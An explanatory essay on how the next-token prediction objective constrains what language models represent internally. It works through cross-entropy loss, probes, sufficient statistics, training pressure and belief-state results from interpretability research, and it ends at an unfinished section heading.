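# How the training objective shapes what a language model represents, and what that means for interpreting it

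## What a language model is trained to predict

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every item that could come next. The systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models of this kind. Before developers teach them to follow instructions, they run them over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust them to give higher probability to whatever comes next. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, calls this a "general recipe" for training large language models.

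People choose the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes, and it determines how the model's predictions are scored. It does not specify what the model represents internally, which is what interpretability researchers want to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, summarizes this as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The open question is how much we can infer about what a model learns from its training objective.

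### Tokens

A language model receives text as tokens rather than as words or letters. Tokens are the items of a fixed vocabulary that developers compile from the statistics of a large corpus, and a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into them before the model receives it. A token can be a word, part of a word, a space, a punctuation mark or a single byte. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the blog post *interpreting GPT*. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that the newer open model OLMo 2 has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and that its tokens average about 4.8 characters each on ordinary web text.

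OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) explains that most English tokens are between one character and one word long, and that a space is usually grouped with the word after it. Different tokenisers can split the same word differently. In "antidisestablishmentarianism", OpenAI's older tokenisers keep "establishment" whole, while GPT-4's splits it into "establish" and "ment".

Bunescu's course notebook *BPE Tokenization using tiktoken* has a sentence short enough to follow all the way through. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts "The perplexing cat sat on the mat." into nine tokens:

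The | perplex | ing | cat | sat | on | the | mat | .

### One sentence through training

Next-token prediction trains a model to give high probability to the token that follows each stretch of text. At the first position, the model receives "The" and should give a high probability to "perplex". At the second, it receives "The perplex" and should give a high probability to "ing". Nine tokens yield eight such predictions, and nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next token.

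Suppose that after "The perplexing cat" the model puts most of its probability on "slept", but the text has "sat". The low probability it gave to "sat" increases the loss, and the model makes its next prediction from "The perplexing cat sat". Giving the model the true preceding text, whatever it predicted, is called teacher forcing, which *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Teacher forcing lets a computer calculate all eight predictions in one pass, because the true text is available from the start.

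During generation, by contrast, the software picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, so each prediction depends on the tokens picked earlier, including any mistakes. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) treats the two procedures as distinct modes of next-token prediction. The training described so far uses only teacher forcing.

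After the model makes its predictions, an algorithm computes whether raising or lowering each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would reduce the prediction error, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. It then repeats this with more text. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model by current standards, has 1.23 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on up to nine trillion tokens.

### The loss

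The loss on a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 1 gives zero. The table shows this calculation for the sentence, using invented but plausible probabilities.

| Text supplied | True next token | Probability given to it | Cost (nats) |
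|---|---|---|---|
| The | perplex | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| The perplex | ing | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| The perplexing | cat | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The perplexing cat | sat | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| … sat | on | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| … sat on | the | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| … sat on the | mat | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| … on the mat | . | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The average of these costs is the cross-entropy loss, here 21.86 / 8 = 2.73 nats per token, or 3.94 bits with logarithms to base 2. In symbols, with N predictions and p the model's probability:

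loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it)

Multiplying the eight probabilities instead gives about 3 in 10 billion, which is the model's probability for the rest of the sentence after "The". Taking the logarithm turns that product into the sum in the last column. A model that predicts only one token ahead therefore assigns a probability to every possible text, however long.

Before today's language models existed, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of a text to estimate how predictable English is. Scheibner and colleagues remark that training now essentially optimises performance at this guessing game.

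Two tokens, "perplex" and "cat", account for nearly three quarters of the loss in the table. Their loss would stay high even with more training, because some of it comes from the text itself. For example, few sentences that open with "The" continue with "perplex".

Suppose that after some context, writers put "mat" 80% of the time and "sofa" 20%. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two words averages 0.69. A model that puts 0.99 on "mat" and 0.01 on "sofa" does worst, averaging 0.93, because one time in five the next word is "sofa" and the loss is 4.61. A model therefore increases its average loss when it gives the most likely token more probability than its actual frequency.

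In general, with p for the true distribution of the next token and q for the model's:

Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

The left side is the expected loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which is the average loss of a predictor that has the true distribution. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's distribution differs from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. As Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues point out in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), the entropy does not depend on the model's parameters, so training can lower the expected loss only by reducing the divergence. An ideal model would match the true distribution. After "The food was", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*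 (2020), it would give "delicious", "expensive", "bland" and every other continuation a probability equal to how often writers use it there.

The "true" distribution here describes only how texts like those in the training corpus continue, including their errors. If most writers repeat a mistake in some context, the ideal predictor gives that mistake a high probability.

No one can tell from a loss of 2.73 nats alone how much of it is entropy and how much is gap, as Arora and Goyal (2023) observe in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. The usual workaround is a rough estimate of the entropy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss that any of its models reached, about 0.71 bits per byte of text. That figure is an upper bound on the entropy, and a better model would lower it.

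### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers; the largest version of GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers in each. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a part known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each part adds its result to what was already there:

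vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum through the layers the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Because each layer adds to the sum, an early layer's contribution stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

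Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At "sat", the model can use "The perplexing cat sat" but not "on the mat". Without this restriction, training would be pointless, because the model receives the whole sentence at once and could copy each answer from the next position.

After the last layer, an output head (a matrix with one row per vocabulary item) converts the hidden state at each position into a score for every token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model predicts the next token directly from the final hidden state at the last position. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) notes that this state has had access to every earlier token through attention. Attention uses the hidden states at earlier positions, so each hidden state contributes to the prediction at its own position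 and can contribute to later ones.

The output head can also be used to inspect a model's hidden states, though crudely. The post *interpreting GPT* applied it to hidden states from the middle of GPT-2 and often got recognisable guesses. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top continuation was "oreceptor" partway through the layers and the correct "oregressive" by the end. The method recovers only what already resembles a token prediction, and the post warns that hidden states may hold other information that it misses.

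### Features, probes and interventions

To look for that other information, researchers use the more general notion of a feature, which is a property of the text or the world that one can read off a hidden state. A feature is usually a direction in the hidden state, meaning that a weighted sum of the state's numbers, with fixed weights, rises and falls with the property. Barez and colleagues use the word only for structures that also affect what the model does.

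The standard tool for finding features is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property from another model's hidden states. To test whether hidden states carry the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, a researcher might collect them from several thousand sentences, label each one singular or plural, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the hidden states contain the information in a form it can read. But the language model may not use that information. The researcher chose the property and trained the classifier, so *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treats a probe's success as evidence of correlation only.

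Testing whether a model uses the information in a hidden state requires an intervention, which means changing the hidden state partway through the computation and seeing how the output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) does this with models that process strings of brackets. A probe finds the directions in the hidden state that encode how deeply nested the current position is. Everything along those directions is subtracted from the hidden state, and the model continues from there. The same is then done with an equal number of random directions. If removing the probe's directions hurts the predictions no more than removing random ones, the model was not relying on the probe's directions for its output, even though depth could be read from that layer. Other interventions copy in a hidden state from a run on a different text, or add a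 direction to push the output one way.

### From the output to the inside

The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so two models with the same probabilities get the same loss even if their layers compute different hidden states. Barez and colleagues warn that identical behaviour can come from radically different computations.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer for the final layer. It starts from a known theorem that if two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map, provided the vectors involved span the whole space. Any direction that can be read in the first model then has a counterpart in the second. Real models are never exactly equal, though, and the guarantee fails when they are only nearly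 equal. The paper constructs pairs of models whose distributions are as close as one likes but whose final hidden states are not related by any linear map. It shuffles the output vectors among the tokens and moves the hidden states to match, so that both models give the highest probability to the same token in every context. Lengthening the output vectors then pushes that probability towards 1 in both models, so their distributions converge even though their hidden states are still not linearly related.

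A construction shows that something can happen, but not that training produces it. Nielsen and colleagues did find markedly dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well, but in their synthetic experiments wider networks learned more similar representations.

The loss still partly constrains the model's hidden states. A model can only give two contexts different next-token probabilities if its hidden states differ between them. We can therefore ask which distinctions between contexts lower the loss, which do not affect it, and why hidden states encode some that are not needed to predict the next token.

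The answers depend on what the model is trained to predict, which isn't always just the next token. BERT, an influential model from 2018, learned to fill in masked tokens from the words on both sides. Teoh reports that some recent models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, learn to predict several future tokens alongside the next one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds the model's own next hidden state as a target. In post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor into an assistant, developers often replace the true next token with a reward, which is a score for an answer the model wrote.

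## What good prediction requires a model to keep, and what it may forget

A transformer predicts the next token from a single vector, the final hidden state at the last position. The context can run to thousands of tokens, but it can affect the prediction only through this vector. We can work out what the vector must contain, at least for a model that predicts perfectly.

### A summary as good as the whole past

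A predictive sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that predicts what comes next as well as the whole past does:

p(next | past) = p(next | summary)

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) argue in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that the hidden state of a perfect next-token predictor should be a summary of this kind. If s is the final hidden state and g(s) is the prediction that the output head makes from it, then a perfect model has g(s) = p(next | past) for every past. All pasts that lead to the same s therefore have the same true next-token distribution, g(s). Since p(next | s) is an average of the distributions for those pasts, it also equals g(s). So p(next | s) = p(next | past), which is the definition of such a summary.

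By the same reasoning, a model may forget the difference between two pasts that have the same true next-token distribution. Giving them the same final state doesn't raise the loss, but merging pasts with different distributions does.

Consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, that has come up heads 7 times in 10 tosses. If the bias towards heads is θ, any particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, whatever its order. Averaging θ with these weights gives the probability that the next toss is heads:

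p(heads next) = (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8/12

Suppose a model predicts tosses of a coin whose bias is fixed but unknown, with all biases equally likely beforehand. The model can forget the order of past tosses and keep only the number of heads and the number of tosses, which reduces the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses to 11 possible counts of heads. If only the next toss matters, it can forget more, because seven heads in ten tosses and one head in one toss both give a 2/3 probability of heads. A belief state, which is a summary sufficient for predicting the whole future, would have to keep those two records distinct.

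### Three kinds of data

Zhang and colleagues identify the summary for three kinds of data. One is exchangeable data, such as coin tosses, where reordering a sequence does not change its probability. Here the summary is the textbook sufficient statistic. For numbers drawn from a bell curve of unknown centre and width, it is the count, mean and variance of the numbers so far.

Other sequences come from a process with a hidden state that changes from step to step, where each state produces symbols with its own probabilities. Here a sufficient summary is the posterior distribution over the state, which means how probable each state is given everything observed:

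p(next | past) = Σ p(next | state) × p(state | past)

In the remaining case, one hypothesis from a fixed list generated the entire sequence. The probability of each hypothesis given the data is then sufficient.

To test whether transformers hold these summaries, the researchers trained small three-layer models on synthetic data and fitted probes to their hidden states. For the hidden-state process, which had four states and 64 symbols, a linear probe recovered the posterior with 91% accuracy. They also probed for the same posterior one position later, when the model had read another symbol and that posterior was out of date. Accuracy dropped to 67% and varied widely between runs, as one would expect if the model discards what it no longer needs. Some of their other comparisons are less informative. In one, the probe had to recover a quantity that depended on a symbol the model had not yet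 read, so its score had to be low.

In the case with a list of hypotheses, each sequence was a set of points scattered inside one of 784 possible rectangles. After 50 points, a probe identified the right rectangle 99.5% of the time. In the hardest version, with 20 points and a grid of uneven widths, its accuracy was 66%.

In the bell-curve experiment, the probes recovered the mean of the numbers and also their spread, although the theory does not strictly predict that the model would keep the spread. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the model infers the full sufficient statistic. But they also note that the best strategy for that model's loss was to predict the mean of the numbers so far, which does not require the spread, so the hidden state carried more than the loss required.

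A hidden state of 128 numbers could store ten tokens, and a probe could then compute the summary from those copies. To check for this, the researchers probed the state at the tenth position for each of the first ten tokens. The probe recovered the tenth token exactly but the other nine only poorly. Some correlation with the earlier tokens was inevitable, since any number drawn from a bell curve gives some evidence of where the others lie. The researchers conclude that memorisation was generally absent.

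### Training pressure

Sufficiency is all or nothing, and it does not distinguish a fact that matters on every line from one that matters once in a library. For that we need a quantity. Training pressure is the fall in expected loss that a model gains by carrying a given piece of information. Let S be what the model already carries at some position and F the extra information. The lowest average loss achievable from S is the entropy H(next | S), and adding F lowers it to H(next | S, F). So:

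training pressure of F = average over positions of [H(next | S) − H(next | S, F)]

The difference in brackets is the information, in nats, that F adds about the next token. It is never negative, and for most facts it is zero in most positions.

Suppose that knowing a minor composer's birthplace raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.54 at one position in 10,000. This lowers the loss by about 1 nat at that position, or 0.0001 nats per token on average. Now suppose that a text contains a choice between British and American spelling once every 200 tokens, and that knowing the writer's habit turns an even guess into a certainty. This lowers the loss by about 0.69 nats at each choice, or 0.0035 nats per token on average. With these invented numbers, the training pressure to track the spelling habit is about 35 times the pressure to remember the birthplace.

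How much a feature improves prediction depends on what else the model represents. If the model already represents the writer's nationality, also representing their spelling habit helps much less, because the habit mostly follows from the nationality.

Models tend to learn rare facts late because training adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the average loss, and a fact that affects few predictions produces few adjustments. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) shows this in a small experiment with two common classes, which appeared in many contexts, and two rare ones, which appeared in one context each. The model began to separate the common classes by step 13 and to recognise the rare ones around step 30, but at step 55 it was still learning to tell the rare ones apart. A model may never learn some facts, because it has a limited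 number of parameters and a fact that reduces the loss by only 0.0001 nats competes with everything else those parameters could store.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) derives a similar weighting for tokens. It splits the excess loss into two terms, one for how well the model matches the overall frequencies of tokens and another for how well it matches the contexts in which each token appears. The second term multiplies each token's error by the token's frequency, so even a large error on a rare token adds very little to the loss.

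The same units limit how much an imperfect model can have lost. Suppose a model's average loss is ε nats above the entropy of the text. The best possible prediction from its hidden state is at least as good as the prediction it actually makes, so:

H(next | hidden state) − H(next | past) ≤ ε

The left side is the information about the next token that the past contains and the hidden state lacks. If a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the entropy, its hidden state lacks at most 0.01 nats of this information per token in total. This guarantees a great deal about common patterns but almost nothing about the composer's birthplace, since the hidden state could lack a hundred separate facts worth 0.0001 nats each. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so nobody can calculate ε exactly.

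### Cues that people ignore

A model lowers its loss by using any cue that predicts the next token, including cues that a human reader would miss. People are poor at this task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people work through web text, guessing each token and then seeing the right answer. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, released in 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

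Some of the gap may exist because the participants had not studied where the tokeniser splits words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. They could not tell whether unfamiliar tokens explained the change or the filter had introduced a bias, for instance by removing many rare names.

Models learn to assign a probability to each possible next token, not just to guess the top one, so a second experiment estimated people's loss. Participants saw two candidate tokens and stated how confident they were in each. People did worse than GPT-2 small on this measure too, but the estimate is rough. Participants could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring hard to understand, and anyone who is bad at stating probabilities gets a high loss even if they read well.

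People still write more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to assign a probability to all of them. The predictor therefore has to use capacity on every feature that improves its predictions, including features that don't affect whether a person finds the text coherent. They advise interpretability researchers to expect a model to have more information about a text than they do. A researcher who probes only for properties that a human reader would notice is likely to miss some of what the model represents.

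### Sufficient does not mean minimal

The proof sets a lower limit on what the hidden state contains but no upper limit, because the whole past is itself a sufficient statistic. A minimal sufficient statistic merges every pair of pasts that can be merged without hurting prediction, but merging them does not lower the model's cross-entropy loss.

Transformers almost never merge two contexts completely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden states. Their proof relies on the hidden state being a very smooth function of the parameters. This implies that, for any two prompts, the parameter settings at which the states coincide either include every setting or have zero volume. They cannot include every setting, because one can construct a setting that separates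 the two prompts. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of producing a collision, and gradient descent does not move the parameters to a setting that produces one. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions.

They then recovered prompts from hidden states with an algorithm that goes through the text position by position, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly on GPT-2 small, but it needs the states at every position. They leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the general problem as one with a single correct answer, where the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

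For the coin, this means that a transformer would almost surely reach a different state for each of the 120 possible orders of 7 heads and 3 tails, even if its predictions for all of them matched to many decimal places. It also weakens the memorisation check, because a linear probe that fails to find the first nine tokens shows only that they are not linearly readable. The state may still depend on each of them.

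But the theorem also holds for a randomly initialised network, so it describes the architecture more than the effect of training. Two states can differ even if the difference is not useful.

Even the output probabilities reveal much of the prompt. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, reconstructed 27% of prompts exactly, using only Llama 2 7B's distribution over the next token. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used probabilities from several steps of generation and recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods, in one case raising the rate from 17% to 60%. The distribution over the next token is the minimal summary, since any state that yields it must contain at least that much information. For a coin, the distribution is one number, but for language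 it is tens of thousands, and two different prompts will rarely agree on all of them. So a language model that must predict perfectly can forget much less than the coin example suggests.

A coarser measurement, however, suggests that a model can lose information about its input as it trains. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning is Forgetting* that training is a form of lossy compression, like saving a photograph as a JPEG. They compare each hidden state with a set of random reference directions and record roughly which ones it points towards, so states that point in nearly the same direction count as nearly the same. By this measure, OLMo 2 7B first gained information about the output, meaning the upcoming tokens. For most of the rest of training, it slowly lost information about its input while roughly keeping its information about the output. The 1B version went through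 the first phase but failed to compress in the second. Across 47 open models, those that held more information about the output per bit about the input tended to score higher on benchmarks (correlation 0.52).

These findings are consistent with the injectivity theorem, because each prompt can produce a unique hidden state even if most of the variation among those states reflects only what helps prediction. Conklin and colleagues could measure information only about runs of at most four tokens, because longer runs are too rare to count. They found that most of the information in the models was about these short runs, but their method cannot show which details of a long document a model keeps.

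### The format is not fixed

A model that needs the count of heads can instead store the proportion of heads or the log odds, as long as it also has the number of tosses, because later layers can recover the count from either. Any recoding that the rest of the network can undo leaves the loss unchanged.

For the final layer, Wang gives the exact algebra. The score of a token is the inner product of its output vector E with the hidden state h. Take any invertible matrix A, replace h with Ah, and replace E with (A⁻¹)ᵀE. The score does not change:

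((A⁻¹)ᵀE) · (Ah) = E · h

For instance, doubling the first number in every hidden state and halving the first number in every output vector would leave the model's predictions unchanged but alter the distances and angles between its hidden states. A researcher who reads meaning into those distances is therefore interpreting something the loss did not determine.

A linear probe still works after this change, because it can fit new weights that cancel A. It may fail if an earlier layer recodes the information nonlinearly. In the bell-curve experiments, a linear probe recovered the more complicated properties of the posterior only approximately, and Zhang and colleagues got a closer match from a probe with a hidden layer. Some of the information that had seemed missing was present in a form the linear probe could not recover.

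Many solutions have the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training reaches. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* studies which solutions gradient descent reaches in models simple enough to analyse. Some researchers add another objective to favour a particular geometry.

### What the loss does say about geometry

With extra assumptions, we can still derive much about how hidden states are arranged. Zhao and Thrampoulidis start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context anywhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. After subtracting each column's average, they apply singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Under idealised training, the vectors for words and contexts closely follow these patterns, although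 the model never builds the table. Words that can follow the same contexts end up with similar vectors.

The toy dataset has sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", followed by the name of a plant or an animal. The strongest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next strongest separates mammals from other animals. Stronger patterns also appear earlier in training. In a simplified model that uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, the time a pattern takes to appear is inversely proportional to its strength, so a pattern half as strong takes twice as long. A two-layer transformer trained on the toy data learned the patterns in the same order. It separated animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and learned finer distinctions between epochs 40 and 200.

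On more natural text, single patterns usually had no meaning a person could name. Recognisable groups such as past-tense verbs and months appeared only when the researchers combined five to seven patterns. The theory also assumes that hidden states have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, and that training can place each context's vector anywhere. The largest GPT-2 has 1,600-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it computes every vector with the same layers.

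Almost every long context occurs only once in the training data, with one observed continuation, so the table has little overlap from which to learn that two contexts are similar. Existing theory predicts that training to completion will then push contexts with different next tokens equally far apart, whatever the contexts mean. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this on three toy languages. In the simplest, the input named a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, and the answer was a combined label such as "red circle". Early in training, contexts that shared a colour or a shape lay closer together, even though the loss did not reflect any similarity between labels. By epoch 10,000 this arrangement had weakened, and the larger models had moved towards the predicted equal spacing.

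So a model can have a meaningful geometry at one point in training and lose much of it later, even though the objective and dataset stay the same. Language models generally see most of their text only once or a few times, so they may never reach the later stage. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether they do.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. They suppose that hidden concepts, such as the topic or the language, generate the text. If a model predicts the next token correctly, they prove, its final hidden state h is approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of those concepts:

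h ≈ A × log p(concepts | context) + b

This would help explain why linear probes so often work. It also refines the earlier result about hidden-state processes, because it covers how the model represents the posterior as well as whether it does. The main conditions are that the output vectors are varied enough and that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts. In simulations, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the observed data determined them more fully.

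The evidence from real models is weaker. Liu and colleagues took 27 pairs of inputs that each differ in one concept, measured the direction between the two hidden states in each pair, and trained a classifier for each concept. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each classifier lined up with its own concept's direction and much less with the others. But the directions and the classifiers came from the same pairs, so they would probably have lined up even if the theorem were false.

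Wang's main theorem concerns the output vectors, and needs no assumption about hidden concepts. It shows that the distance between two tokens' output vectors reflects how different their typical contexts are, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee requires that the vectors are not badly stretched in some directions, and it has an error term:

error = √(ε / frequency of the rarer token)

Here ε is again the model's excess loss. If ε is 0.0001 nats, the error is 0.1 for a token that makes up 1% of the text. For a token that occurs once in 100,000, the error is 3.2. This is larger than the whole scale, so the theorem doesn't constrain where that token's vector should be.

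## Situations that share a next token but not a future

A summary of the past can be enough to predict the next token but not the one after it. In the coin example, seven heads in ten tosses and one head in one toss give the same prediction for the next toss but different predictions for a run of heads. Researchers have studied in several ways whether models trained to predict the next token distinguish such situations, and their answers seem to conflict.

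### A process worked by hand

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the difference with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose someone knows this rule but joins the stream at an unknown point. The process is equally likely to be at any of its three steps, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is:

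1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2

The next two bits are "00" only if the random bit comes next and is 0. The fixed 0 always follows the random bit, so the probability is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

Now suppose the observer has seen "10". Either the 1 was the fixed 1 and the 0 was the random bit, or the 1 was the random bit and the 0 was the fixed 0. Both are equally likely. The fixed 0 comes next in the first case and the fixed 1 in the second, so the next bit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the next two bits can't be "00", because if the next bit is 0, it is the fixed 0, which is always followed by a 1.

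| Seen so far | Next step is the fixed 0 / fixed 1 / random bit | Next bit is 0 | Next two bits are 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every row has the same value in the "next bit" column, which is a sufficient summary for predicting the next token. The probabilities over steps are different in each row. They are a belief state, and they are sufficient for predicting the whole future.

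An observer can update a belief state one token at a time. Let T(i → j, x) be the probability that a process at step i emits x and moves to step j. Then:

new belief in j = Σᵢ belief in i × T(i → j, x) / probability of x

Suppose the three steps start with probability 1/3 each and the first bit is 1. The fixed 1 contributes 1/3 and leads to the random step. The random step contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and leads to the fixed 0. Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives a belief of 2/3 in the random step and 1/3 in the fixed 0. If the next bit is 0, each of these contributes 1/3, which gives the second row of the table.

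A recurrent network, which reads text by updating a single summary with each new token, has to keep these rows distinct. If it merged "nothing" with "10" and then read a 0, it would have to make the same prediction in both cases. But the next bit is certainly 1 after "100" and is 1 only two times in three after a lone "0", so the merger would make the network's predictions worse one step later. Shai and colleagues cite a general theorem that a recurrent network that predicts every next token as well as possible must retain all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future.

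In a transformer, later positions can also use the hidden states at earlier ones, so Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers much less obvious. They hypothesise that an optimal transformer still represents the belief state at each position, perhaps spread over several layers.

### Reading belief states off a small transformer

To test this, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on processes whose belief states they could calculate. They ran every possible input through a trained model and recorded the hidden state a at each position. For each one they also had the correct belief state b. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the weights W and offsets c that make the following as accurate as possible:

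b ≈ Wa + c

Their first process has three states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one of the three states. The points for all inputs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional space of the model's final hidden states, and the hidden states projected onto that plane formed almost the same fractal.

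A regression with 64 inputs can produce spurious patterns, so the researchers ran several controls. A regression fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also absent early in training and sharpened as the loss fell.

However, the fractal does not show that the model represents more than it needs to predict the next token. In this process, belief states that are far apart also have next-token distributions that are far apart, so a model that represented only those distributions would produce much the same fractal.

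In a second process, situations can share a next-token distribution but have different futures. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows where a group of three begins and has just seen its first bit. If that bit was 0, the next two are "00" or "11". If it was 1, they are "01" or "10". In both cases, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share their next-token distribution with others.

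For each pair of belief states, the researchers compared the distance between their representations in the model with the distance between the belief states themselves, and then with the distance between their next-token distributions. The belief-state distances fit much better (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the next-token distances did (0.31). The comparison somewhat favors belief states, because the researchers found the representation by fitting a regression to them. But the regression could not have separated situations with the same next token unless the model's hidden states differed between them.

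The regression recovered the belief states only when the researchers joined the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, and not from the last layer or any other single layer. This result is less secure than the first, because joining layers gives the regression more inputs and the paper describes its shuffled and held-out controls only for the fractal process. The result does fit the theory. The output head needs only the next-token distribution, so a model can discard the rest of the belief state before the last layer.

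The experiments also do not show whether the model computes belief states by anything like the update rule. A linear arrangement is not inevitable either, since Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly.

### Why the last hidden state carries no guarantee

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn et al., 2024) proves that a model can reach the lowest possible next-token loss even if its final hidden state is not a belief state. The proof uses a language with just two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB. The best predictor has a loss of 1 bit on the first token and none on the other two.

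Suppose a model has the same final hidden state after "A" as after "B". Both are always followed by C, so the model can still predict C with certainty. At the next position, it has different states for "AC" and "BC", and it again predicts the next token perfectly. Its loss is optimal, but no one could tell from the final hidden state after the first token whether the text will continue "CA" or "CB".

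The model recovers at the third token because it can still attend to the first. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* explains the intuition behind the theorem in the same way, saying that attention can look up past tokens when they are needed, so the model is under no pressure to pack all relevant information into one vector at every step.

Predicting several tokens at once doesn't fix this if the model predicts each one separately. Hu and colleagues show this with the texts DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means that the next letter is doubled and S means it is not. After either D or S, each later token is A half the time, so a model that predicts the tokens one by one can represent D and S the same way. D and S differ only in which combinations of the two tokens can follow, as in the process with the two random bits. Other objectives, including the one Hu and colleagues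 propose, do force the model to represent belief states.

The theorem establishes that a perfect next-token predictor without a belief state exists, but not that training finds one. Under the definition Hu and colleagues use, training is very unlikely to do so. They count a vector as a belief state if some function of it, however complicated, can generate the correct distribution over futures. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different final hidden states in a real transformer. The final state therefore almost surely determines the entire prompt, and with it the distribution over futures, so it qualifies as a belief state. Next-token training doesn't guarantee a compact belief state, meaning one in a form that a simple function can use. The second process that Shai and colleagues studied seems to be an example where training didn't produce one, since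 linear regression could not recover the belief states from the last layer.

### Many unknowns at once

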